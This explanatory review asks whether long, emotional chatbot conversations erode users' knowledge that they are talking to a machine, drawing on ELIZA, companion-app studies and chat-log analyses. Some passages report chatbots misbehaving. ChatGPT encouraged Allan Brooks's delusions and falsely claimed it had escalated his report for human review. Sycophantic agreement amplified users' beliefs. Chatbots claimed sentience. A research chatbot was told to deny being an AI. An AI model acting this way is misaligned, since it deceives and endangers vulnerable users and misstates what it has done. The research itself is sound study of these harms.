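# Does Knowing You Are Talking to a Machine Survive a Long, Emotional Conversation?

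## What it means to know that you are talking to a machine

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most people who talk to one know it is a program, yet many confide in it, grow fond of it or take its advice on serious matters. People also confided in ELIZA, one of the earliest chatbots, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s.

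*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans a typed sentence for a keyword, matches the sentence to a template and builds a reply from the pieces. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" matches a template of "I am" followed by any words, and the program puts those words after "How long have you been", whatever they mean. The program's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands a patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist who hears about a boat trip can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the speaker's sense of being understood.

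The most often told story about ELIZA is about Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that she had watched him work on the program over a long period and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He wrote, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." He retold the story in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), writing that she had watched him for many months and "therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). In 1967 he had stated as fact that she knew, whereas here he inferred it, and he does not report asking her in either version. He also came to see the episode as more troubling. In 1967 he took it as a sign that the program kept up an "illusion of understanding", but by 1976 he was writing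 of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence that she was deluded. Weizenbaum was watching her type, and people who write diaries also don't want anyone reading over their shoulder, though they know a diary isn't a person. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in the role, so a user who typed as if to a psychiatrist may only have been following instructions. Berry and Ciston warn that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" in the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed, which exists in several edited versions. Other users did mistake ELIZA for a person. An essay on The Mail Archive quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The secretary interests people because, by his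 account, she knew it was a program and still didn't treat the conversation as trivial.

### Believing it, having it in mind, acting on it

Knowing that you are talking to a machine can mean several things. Suppose a woman called Ruth lives alone and talks for an hour every night to a companion app, a chatbot built around a lasting character and an ongoing relationship with the user. She chose the character's name and face. Over the months she has told it about her divorce, her drinking and a quarrel with her sister.

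Ruth has *identity knowledge* if she believes that the other party is a machine. The test is what she would answer if somebody asked her. *Salience* is whether that belief is in her mind at a given moment, such as while she is typing about her sister. *Use of the knowledge* means that the belief changes something she feels, says, believes or does.

Believing that you are talking to a machine, having that belief in mind and acting on it do not always occur together. Ruth might think "this is only software" in the middle of a conversation, mean it, and go on crying, confiding and taking the app's advice about her drinking exactly as she would with a friend. On another night the thought never occurs to her, yet she leaves out her surname and her employer because in her first week she made a rule never to give them to a piece of software, and the rule has become habit. Her knowledge still shapes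 what she types, although it is not salient.

Identity knowledge is the awkward case, because a belief that Ruth has lost cannot strictly be in her mind. The closest case is one in which she still thinks about what she is talking to, and acts on what she believes, but now believes the wrong thing. For example, she begins to suspect that an employee of the company writes some of the replies, thinks about it constantly, and becomes guarded.

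Researchers have to test for each of these differently. Asking Ruth whether she is talking to a machine is enough to test identity knowledge, but it can't test salience, because the question itself brings the machine to mind. To establish use, researchers have to compare what Ruth does with what she would have done if she had believed a person was typing.

A further distinction matters just as much. "This is a machine" and "machines cannot feel or understand" are separate beliefs, and Ruth may be certain of one and unsure of the other. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, and interviewed 30 of them. Among the Replika users 27.2% believed that AI is already sentient, that is, capable of good and bad experiences; among the ChatGPT users 8.9% did. Such a person has made no mistake about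 identity: whoever says that an AI is sentient has said that it is an AI. (Nor does the gap show that Replika taught anyone this. The Replika users also had a stronger general tendency to see human traits in technology, so people with that outlook may simply have chosen the companion app.)

In the interviews, Manoli and colleagues found a pattern they call "bounded personhood", in which people form a deep attachment to a chatbot but still do not credit it with real human qualities. Conversations felt real while they were happening, but people's doubts returned when they thought deliberately about what the chatbot was. One young man who used ChatGPT doubted that it was alive but would hesitate to delete the app, because "it feels like a person". He would answer the identity question correctly despite that feeling.

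### Companion apps, general chatbots and voice agents

People who worry about all this usually have companion apps in mind. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes these apps as a large language model with three layers around it: a character definition, a store of memories about the user, and a set of humanlike cues. Replika, which dates from 2017, lets users design an avatar, name it and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Manoli and colleagues cite a figure of over 30 million Replika users by August 2024. On Character.AI, where users write the characters themselves, the cues have included typing indicators, programmed pauses and an occasional "um". Two American states now define the category in law. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. New York's covers systems that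 remember the user between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for writing, searching and programming, but people also bring their troubles to them. About a third of the ChatGPT users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had come to treat it as a confidant or counsellor, several of them after a move or an illness in the family. About half of the Replika users they interviewed also used their companions for practical tasks. Voice agents are AI systems that converse in speech, in an app, on a device or by telephone. They overlap with both general-purpose and companion chatbots. Replika, for example, offers voice calls, although California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes standalone voice assistants.

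Most emotional use happens outside the dedicated apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%) and seldom used AI designed for companionship (5%). In a May 2026 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University put the share at 27% of US adults who use the internet. According to Newsday, that figure includes people who wanted entertainment or relationship advice as well as those who wanted romantic chat or company when alone. Ruth, with her hour a night, belongs to a much smaller group.

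Of the American users in that 27%, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. The questions used the word "AI", so these answers aren't evidence that people had forgotten they were talking to a machine. Some may believe that a machine can understand or care, while others may mean only that the AI talks to them considerately. An agree-or-disagree question can't distinguish the two.

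### An evening, a month, a year

It also matters whether someone has had one long conversation, weeks of daily use, or a relationship of months or years. People can easily stop thinking about a fact during an evening, but it would be surprising if Ruth stopped believing by midnight something she believed at dinner. Over years, people seem more likely to change their beliefs and to form habits, whether protective or not.

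Evidence about one of these lengths does not carry over to another. Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and a second trial in which other people had a single conversation. In the four-week trial, people's early ratings overstated how engaging they would continue to find a warm, friendship-seeking model, so the first session was a poor guide to the twentieth. Those four weeks add up to only 100 to 200 minutes of talk. Manoli and colleagues admitted only people who used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, so the lightest user in their study spent about as long on it in one week as people in the four-week trial did in total. One of their interviewees had been in what he called a virtual relationship for two years. Neither team observed a single conversation that lasted for hours.

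Weizenbaum's secretary had typed only a few sentences to ELIZA when she asked him to leave the room. Whatever she meant by the request, the conversation had been too short to erode her knowledge that ELIZA was a machine, so this famous story is not evidence that long conversations do so.

### The argument

Erosion is nevertheless what many people fear, and the fear rests on an argument that can be set out in four steps:

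1. The person knows at the start that the other party is a machine.
2. This knowledge restrains closeness, confiding and trust.
3. Long emotional talk removes the knowledge or drives it out of mind.
4. So the restraint lapses, and closeness, confiding and reliance grow unchecked.

The claim that users know at the start that they are talking to a machine seems safe for companion apps. Ruth, for example, downloaded hers and picked its face. Users who say early on that they are talking to a human being would be evidence against the claim. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were hard to convince that his program was not human, and a voice agent that phones people without saying it is a machine could lead more people to make the same mistake. A user who thinks the software is conscious would not be evidence against the claim, because that user still knows it is software.

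It is harder to establish whether knowing restrains the user. An experimenter can give two groups the same replies and tell one group that a machine wrote them and the other that a person did. If both groups feel equally close to the writer, confide equally and follow the advice equally often, the knowledge restrains none of these responses, and the question becomes why people respond socially to something they know is a machine. The effect might also differ between closeness, confiding and trust. Knowing might even make people confide more, which is the reverse of what the argument requires. In the American survey 39% said that they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent, quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), explained, "It feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged." If Ruth talks about her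 drinking because no person is listening, she would say less if she lost the knowledge that she was talking to a machine. Trust is further complicated because a user can know what an app is without knowing what its maker wants from her, which is a matter of persuasion knowledge.

The claim that long emotional conversations weaken people's knowledge that they are talking to a machine could mean two things. People might lose the knowledge, in which case some long-term users should give the wrong answer when asked. Evidence against this would be people who have spent years with an AI companion and still say without hesitation that it is a machine. Or people might keep the knowledge but stop thinking about it, in which case asking them directly can't test the claim. Evidence against this second version would be people who mention that they are talking to a machine, or take it into account, as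 often during the most emotional stretches of a conversation as they did at the beginning. In both versions the change has to develop over time and come from the emotion, so an equally long conversation about something dull should have less effect. Kirk and colleagues included a similar comparison in their trials by randomly assigning people to personal and emotional topics or to British policy debates, though the results they report are mostly ratings of the AI's appeal and markers of attachment.

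The conclusion assumes something the four steps leave out, that the knowledge works only while it is in mind. Ruth's habit of withholding her surname is a small counterexample. The conclusion also implies that losing the knowledge causes closeness to grow. If closeness rises month by month even among people who say throughout that they are talking to a machine, and who plainly have it in mind, then something else is causing the rise. A reminder would also test the argument. If the argument is right, showing Ruth a notice at eleven at night that she is talking to software should bring back some of the reserve she had in her first week. If she instead reads it, agrees with it and carries on as before, then either the fact had never left her mind or it had never held her back, and her attachment could keep growing for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

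## Do long-term users stop believing it is a machine?

The strongest form of the erosion argument is that long-term users stop believing the chatbot is a machine. Several teams have asked people who had used a chatbot for months or years, in various ways, what they think it is.

### What users say their companion is

Manoli and colleagues interviewed heavy users who were deeply attached to their Replikas but still knew they were talking to a machine. One man of 52 described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He took her for walks in the park on his phone, but he called it a "make-believe" world and said it wasn't the same as walking there with a human being and holding hands. A woman of 50 asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it ought to advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or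 two. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, but she also knew how to erase the conversation from its memory, and then did so.

In the study's survey, Replika users ranked "human" in the upper half of 16 roles their chatbot might play (an average rank of 7.3), while ChatGPT users ranked it much lower (11.2). But this ranking records how people treat the chatbot, not whether they believe it is human, and Replika users ranked friend, advisor, therapist, partner and even assistant higher. When the survey asked more directly whether the chatbot was a person, they averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint.

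Character.AI users often write about having to direct their characters and correct them when they forget the story. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 22,374 posts from the app's Reddit forum and used a language model to sort them by theme. In 23% of the posts, users wanted a character to keep track of the story, often because it had just failed to. One user wrote a summary every four messages to remind the character to be unfriendly. Others deleted replies, or rewrote them hoping the next one would follow the correction. People who do this are treating the character as software, whatever they feel about it. However, they write these posts outside the conversation, for other users, and Ma and colleagues did not set out to measure belief.

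Users also explain a companion's hurtful behavior as a software problem. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) reports that when a companion made a discriminatory remark, users often blamed the training data, the design or the developers' biases rather than the companion's intent. Several called their companion an "AI Baby" and feared, as a parent might, that other users were corrupting it, which assumes that the software learns from the people who use it.

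### Ontological uncertainty

A user who has decided that the companion is a machine can still be unsure of much else about it. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. They recruited through Chinese social media, mainly RedNote. Nineteen participants were women, and all were aged 21 to 34. They had used chatbots for between two weeks and 30 months, averaging six months. Seventeen used ChatGPT and six used Character.AI. The interviewers first asked about the relationship in general, then steered towards moments of doubt, discomfort or confusion.

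Zhang and Xie use the term *ontological uncertainty* for doubt about what kind of being the companion is, specifically whether it has consciousness, intentions or feelings. One woman asked ChatGPT why it was so determined to say that it had chosen her: "Aren't you required to strictly execute the code in response to user requests?" She doubted whether code can choose, a question she could not have asked anyone she took for a human. Another interviewee said, "You know that this is false, that it's just the algorithm at work", and added that the words still moved her to tears, which she found confusing. A third, in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, kept wondering whether it was an intelligent being or only the user's own reflection, neither of which would be a human typing the replies.

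Interviewees repeatedly compared chatbots to a mirror. Chatbots agree with and flatter their users so readily that several interviewees doubted there was anyone else in the conversation, and one asked whether people in these relationships fall in love with the AI or with themselves. Users with this worry fear that the companion is too little, whereas the erosion argument predicts that they will come to see it as more than a machine.

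Interviewees moved back and forth between treating the chatbot as a partner and as "just a machine". Repetitive replies and abrupt changes of subject reminded them that it was a machine. Some also changed their view on purpose. One had long refused to correct or regenerate replies, believing this would make the relationship inauthentic. This person later decided that "regarding it as an AI rather than a living being" gave a smoother experience.

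The interviewees also feared that an update would wipe out a personality, or that the company was using affection to sell subscriptions. Both fears make sense only if the companion is a software product.

Zhang and Xie also argue that people increasingly question what the companion is as the relationship deepens. If so, closeness has roughly the opposite effect from the one the erosion argument assumes. But their evidence for this is thin. They interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe doubt growing, and they asked for moments of uncertainty, so they were bound to hear about them. They also do not report how many of the 25 participants held each doubt.

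### Suspecting a person behind the character

Suspecting that an employee is typing the replies is the clearest way a user can lose the knowledge that they are talking to a machine. Documented examples from companion apps are hard to find. Zhang and Xie's interviewees voiced many doubts, but the paper reports none about a hidden human operator.

The closest evidence comes from other settings. *The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System* describes an early chatbot for foreign-language learners on a website that did not say whether a person or a program was answering. Most users realised within a few exchanges that it was a program because its replies were irrelevant, and very few doubted it. Modern chatbots do not have this flaw, but in recent experiments 98 to 99% of participants still recognised an unlabelled chatbot as a machine.

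*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration (2020)* describes the reverse case, in which researchers told participants they were working with an AI system while a person secretly typed its replies. Afterwards, the researchers asked how participants thought the system worked, without hinting at the trick. Only 13 people (10.4%) suspected a human, mostly because the operator had made a typing error or taken too long. Others confidently gave technical explanations, including a programmer who said the bot parsed words and checked them against a database. People seem to base their belief about whether they are talking to a machine largely on what they have been told, and here most kept that belief even though it was false. This suggests that fluent, humanlike conversation alone would not make someone who has installed a companion app and chosen its name stop believing it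 is a machine.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. These people seem the most likely to have stopped believing they were talking to a machine. Allan Brooks's case is among the best documented. Steven Adler (2025) analysed Brooks's transcripts, with his permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. They run to over a million words. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical vulnerabilities in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It also urged him to build a tractor beam and to warn the National Security Agency.

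Brooks's false beliefs were about the world and himself, and none was that ChatGPT was a person. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that the matter needed to be reported to OpenAI immediately, which is how someone speaks to a company's product.

ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation internally. Brooks was sceptical and asked if that was true. ChatGPT said it was, and that it had also triggered a moderation flag "manually". When he asked about the status of the report a few hours later, it said the conversation was "marked for human review" as a serious incident. These claims were all false, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

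So Brooks could be right that he was talking to a machine and still be wrong about what it could do and whether it was telling the truth. Adler mentions another distressed user, later killed in a confrontation with police, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Both men thought people were reading through a channel that did not exist. A notice that they were talking to an AI would not have corrected either mistake. Brooks received a relevant warning afterwards, when OpenAI's support team sent him a generic message about chatbots producing false information and the need to approach ChatGPT critically.

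The remarks that most clearly show Brooks treating ChatGPT as a product come from the end of the episode, when he was already emerging from it, so they are weaker evidence of what he would have said in the middle.

### How a belief can grow between user and chatbot

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that such beliefs build up through *bidirectional belief amplification*. The process begins in training, when companies adjust their models towards replies that human raters score well. Because people like to hear that they are right, the models learn to agree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy.

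Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her sister is turning the family against her. The chatbot replies that her suspicion is understandable and confidently adds another reason for it. Ruth gives weight to its confidence, as she would to a friend's, although a chatbot can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. She also gives more weight to evidence for what she already suspects, so she writes back more certain than before. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so her greater certainty shapes the next answer, which goes further and strengthens her belief again. The same loop can affect her beliefs about the chatbot. If she hints that it cares for her, it may reply as if it does, and she becomes surer that it does. If she also sees less of other people, fewer of them can contradict her. The paper's name comes from *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term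 for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

This loop does not require Ruth to think that she is talking to a human. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that a personal bond makes people less sceptical, but they concede that direct evidence is limited. They cite a chatbot experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) that measured how far people changed their answers to general-knowledge questions. Seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted the change better than seeing it as conscious did. Knowing that it is a machine might even reinforce the loop, because Ruth could suspect a cousin who agreed with her of taking sides, but mistake a machine's agreement for an impartial outside opinion.

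To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. Every conversation opened with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The users had different levels of paranoia, and the researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid user messages in the next turn (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

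No people took part, so the result is mainly evidence about how a chatbot adapts to its input. A frightened person may respond to reassurance or provocation quite differently from GPT-4o-mini imitating one. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative and say nobody knows how common the process is.

### Counting claims of sentience in chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people psychologically harmed by chatbot use, many of them found through a support group. They used a language model to check the messages against 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might say.

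In the average log, about 21% of the user's messages implied or claimed that the chatbot was sentient, and all 19 users sent such messages. The chatbots claimed or implied their own sentience at a similar rate. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience within the next three messages. Belief amplification would produce this pattern, but a correlation cannot establish whether the user was leading the chatbot or the chatbot was leading the user.

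The headline figure of a fifth should be discounted, partly because the code for attributing sentience is broad enough to include questions such as "Do you feel angry?". The language model also applied the code unreliably. In a check of 20 messages, it marked 12 as attributing sentience, but a majority of human raters rejected five of those. If that error rate held throughout, the share would fall to about an eighth. All 19 users attributed sentience, which is unsurprising because the researchers had excluded logs without signs of delusion, and attributing sentience was one of the signs.

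Three users who attributed sentience to a chatbot were badly or mildly wrong about its inner life, but all of them clearly knew it was an AI. One, whose message is the codebook's model example of attributing sentience, marveled at "a large language model" with such depth of feeling. Another promised to stop paying the company that was holding the chatbot "enslaved". A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI. None of the 28 codes covers a user who thinks the chatbot is a human being. The researchers drew up the codes by reading the logs, so they would probably have included one for this belief if it had been common.

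*Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) gives a philosophical explanation for the talk of enslavement. A chatbot's language implies that somebody is there, and a lonely or distressed user may find it hard to accept that nobody is. The user may instead decide that the companion is suppressed or only partly able to get through. A disclaimer that the companion is an AI is then useless, because the user already agrees that it is one and may take the disclaimer as the words of its captor.

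In a few of the logs, users' beliefs went further than this. One user came to see the chatbot as omniscient and sacred. Another identified it with a mystical being from texts the two had written together. If asked what they were talking to, these users might well not have said "a machine", or might have said that something else was speaking through one. That is a loss of identity knowledge, although they took the chatbot for a spirit rather than a human being.

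The message that closes Moore and colleagues' paper is perhaps more typical. In it, a user tells the chatbot "you're just an AI", wonders whether it knew it was lying, and decides to stay because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

### How common lost belief is, and for whom

Recruitment methods weaken the interview studies. Zhang and Xie looked for people who discuss their AI relationships openly online, and such people may be unusually reflective. Someone who had come to believe that their companion was human would also be unlikely to answer a call for users of AI chatbots. Moore and colleagues' sample is skewed in the opposite direction, because the users whose logs they read, or those users' families, had come forward to report harm.

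People may also tell a researcher something different from what they believe while talking to the chatbot. Manoli and colleagues' interviewees said that conversations felt real until they stopped to reflect, and an interview prompts people to reflect. Chat logs avoid this problem because people wrote the messages during the conversation, and even the most deluded messages often address the chatbot as an AI. But a user who writes "you are alive" may be playing a part. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, and still warn of misclassifications.

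With those caveats, mistaking a companion for a human appears to be rare among adults who chose the app themselves, and none of these studies of companion users describes a clear case. Believing that the machine is sentient is much more common. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, between 9% and 27% of heavy users believed this, depending on the chatbot.

Few people seem to develop delusions that the machine is something else, though nobody has measured how many. Brosnahan and Lipińska cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes many delusions unrelated to chatbots, and it does not show whether the distress began before or after the conversations. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or already have a mental illness, particularly psychosis.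 There is less evidence about children. Zhang and Xie excluded people under 21, and the four people in Moore and colleagues' study who gave their ages were all at least 30.

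## Does the knowledge slip out of mind during the conversation?

Long-term users nearly always know what they are talking to when a researcher asks them. But a weaker version of the erosion argument could still be true. Ruth might believe all evening that her companion is software, yet not think about it during the hour she spends typing about her sister.

People hold far more beliefs than they can think about at once. Ruth knows her sister's birthday, but she doesn't think about it until something reminds her. Philosophers call a belief like this *dispositional* and a thought she is having now *occurrent*. Asking Ruth whether she is talking to a machine brings that knowledge to mind within a second, so a correct answer is no evidence that she was thinking about it a minute earlier. Even when she isn't thinking about it, habits such as withholding her surname can still protect her. The erosion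 argument therefore holds only if the knowledge both leaves her thoughts and stops influencing her.

### Absorption in a story

People absorbed in a novel or film can lose sight of the fact that it is invented. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this absorption *transportation*. The story takes up the reader's attention, imagination and feelings together, which leaves little for the room, the page or the fact that an author made it up. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) extend the idea to chatbots. They point out that audiences have real feelings about characters they fully know to be invented, and propose that chatbot users may do something similar, though they did not test this theory.

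*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Chinese-speaking users about their romances with AI. One woman had also set up a chatbot to play her dead grandmother. At first its replies, about early bedtimes and diets, struck her as a stereotype of old people. Then she told it that she hoped her grandmother would always be healthy. She no longer remembered the exact words of the answer, but it made her break down in tears while crossing a street. She said it was as if her grandmother were truly speaking to her. She may well not have been thinking about software at that moment, though "as if" suggests that she knew the difference, at least afterwards.

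The comparison with fiction is limited because a novel doesn't reply. Ruth writes every other message, and the answers depend on what she writes, so she keeps having to decide what to say and to whom. This could make her think of the machine more often than a reader thinks of a novel's author, or it could absorb her more completely than a novel would.

Ruth is also talking about real events. An absorbed reader overlooks the fact that the story never happened, but Ruth's divorce did happen, so she can overlook only the fact that a machine is answering her. Her tears don't show that she has forgotten this, since she might cry just as hard over a letter she never meant to send. And while a reader can put the characters' problems aside after closing the book, Ruth may phone her sister in the morning and act on the app's advice.

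### Looking away on purpose

*The AI Amplifier Effect* comes close to claiming that people become less aware of talking to a machine as they use it more. It argues that users at first insist on the distinction between the real and the algorithmic, but that this distinction becomes less salient as they talk more often. Eight of the 30 participants described their relationship as having turned from virtual to real. But a relationship can be real without the partner being human, and the argument rests on what people recalled in interviews. One user quoted in support of it was still aware that he was talking to a machine, since he said he felt respected although he knew the AI's empathy might not be genuine.

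Several interviewees described deliberately keeping their attention off the machine. One opened the app only late at night, alone in her bedroom with the lights off, to keep the outside world away. Another said that "if you constantly analyze the algorithm, you ruin the romance", and that it took energy to keep the bubble from popping. The paper calls this bubble a *magic circle*, a term from the study of games for a space where people agree to play along. People who avoid thinking about the machine in this way haven't quite forgotten it, because they have to know what to avoid.

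Others seem to keep the knowledge in mind throughout. A man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), who sent his companion photographs of his terrible staff meals, said they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

### A month with Day

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) followed 22 people, aged 24 on average, for about a month as they talked to Day, a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then showed them how Day worked. The researchers had told participants in the consent form that they would be talking to an AI chatbot that mimics human behaviour, but they instructed Day never to call itself an AI, and to claim that it could eat, sleep and feel pain.

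At the start of each session, one language model read a participant's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a set of memories worth mentioning and goals for the next conversation. A second model used these notes to write Day's messages. Day also followed one of two strategies. Under the *vertical* strategy, it explored a subject in depth and persisted when the participant deflected. Under the *horizontal* strategy, it acted bored and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed calendar dates, and 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

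The researchers asked for eight five-minute sessions, but participants talked for an average of 3.4 hours in total. The researchers also told them to write as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear, but Ruth doesn't write that way at eleven at night.

Afterwards, each participant had a 40-minute interview in three stages. They picked out notable moments from their own chat history, then read excerpts from other people's chats, and finally saw Day's profile of them and its memories, goals and strategy.

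Looking back on the month, half the participants said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One felt pushed by its constant questions. Another trolled Day by telling it he liked eating pencils, then stopped because he felt he was being mean to someone. A third worried about Day's feelings even while calling it an AI, saying, "I just hurt this AI's feelings, I need to make up for it."

The reveal changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations. Half went back over moments when Day had seemed to learn from them or take a hint. One had thought that Day learned not to dig deeper, then found out that the horizontal version never digs deeper. Three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence it. Yet 16 still credited Day with adapting to them, and participants kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". One concluded that Day had been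 "the mastermind of our conversation". Another didn't care how Day worked, reasoning that people can vacuum without understanding a vacuum cleaner.

The original paper doesn't report how many people kept talking this way. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that all of them did.

### What people mean when they say Day "wanted" something

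Lapsed attention is a poor explanation for this language. Participants were talking to a researcher who had just shown them Day's goals on a screen, so they were unlikely to have been more aware of the machine at any other point in the month.

Habit of speech explains more. People say that a chess program wants their queen. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), which had people talk to a chatbot on an obsolete Macintosh, one participant was willing to use human terms "for the sake of linguistic simplicity" while understanding that it was "fundamentally just math". "Wanted" is even close to accurate for Day, because the researchers had given it goals, and "wanted depth" fairly summarises the vertical strategy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People can do that while knowing exactly how the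 thing works. The participants' pronouns also fit this reading. Thirteen called Day only "it", and the other nine alternated between "it" and "he" or "she".

But a figure of speech wouldn't make anyone stop trolling. Yun and colleagues propose that people practise *pragmatic anthropomorphism*, meaning that they treat the chatbot as a social partner while remaining aware that it is artificial. This fits the interviews well, but we don't know whether it also describes the chats, because the researchers did not measure what people had in mind while typing. The study does show that people can talk about a chatbot as wanting things while fully aware that it is a machine, so such talk is not evidence that they have forgotten.

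The few published excerpts from the chats are more direct evidence. In one woman's first exchange, Day mentioned eating leftover pizza, and she asked how it could eat pizza if it was an AI. Day denied being one. She later discussed PhD applications and a video game with it, much as she might with a friend. In her last exchange, about 40 days after the first, she asked whether it ever went offline when a user was inactive. She is only one participant, but she was thinking of Day as a machine at both the start and the end of the study.

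### What brings the machine back

Some of the better evidence that people stop noticing they are talking to a machine comes from moments when they notice it again. One participant in the Day study said that in most sessions she came to feel comfortable, until "an answer came by and felt really AI". Eight of the 22 participants found that Day felt fake when it returned to the same topics, and five objected when it claimed to have done something physical, such as making coffee.

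Forgotten details can have the same effect. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees had told his Character.AI friend that it had an injured leg and couldn't walk. He said that when it later forgot the injury, this "pulls me right out of the moment". Others got stock refusals that began with "I'm an AI", or found that an update had made their customised companion generic and robotic. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, a user whose companion changed its tone after an update said it was as if a customer service representative were wearing her lover's face. On-screen notices are meant to have a similar effect, though people may grow used to them.

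When a fault pulls someone out of the moment, it suggests they had forgotten they were talking to a machine, but doesn't prove it. The fault may only have made it harder to play along, as a clumsy special effect can annoy viewers who never forgot they were watching a film.

A chatbot's faults don't always remind users that it is a machine. For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI. Six of them reacted more strongly when a chatbot forgot something personal, using words such as "hurt", "sad" and "disappointed". One compared it to a sister forgetting her birthday. While describing the hurt, the same user said "that you would forget" and then corrected this to "that it would forget". The slip is a small sign that the user thought of the chatbot both as a person and as a machine,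 although it happened in an interview rather than in a conversation with the chatbot.

Some users invent human explanations for a companion's technical faults. One user in *The AI Amplifier Effect* blamed a companion's inconsistent memory on a bad day. Another wrote a story in which her companion had amnesia after a car crash, "just so I wouldn't have to admit the memory context window had reset" (a context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once). She knew exactly what had gone wrong and made up the story to avoid dwelling on it.

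Giving chatbots better memories may not remove these interruptions, because a very good memory can also remind people that they are talking to a machine. One participant found the amount Day remembered "insane", because no friend would remember as much. Another said that its memory made it feel like a person but also like a robot, since people don't always remember such things. If both a chatbot's faults and its unusual abilities remind people that it is a machine, their awareness of this probably comes and goes over a long conversation rather than steadily fading.

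### How to measure it without causing it

Nearly all this evidence comes from people looking back, and even one person's account can be inconsistent. A participant in the Day study said that whenever Day answered, he noticed how it had used the context. He also said he would rather not know how it worked, because he would be "constantly thinking about it", which suggests that he hadn't been.

Asking people during the conversation would avoid relying on memory, but the question itself would remind them that they were talking to a machine. Chat logs avoid that problem, and a remark such as the one about pizza shows that the person had the machine in mind when typing it. But a lack of such remarks doesn't show that the person forgot, because people don't type everything they think. None of the studies described here sampled awareness at random moments in a conversation.

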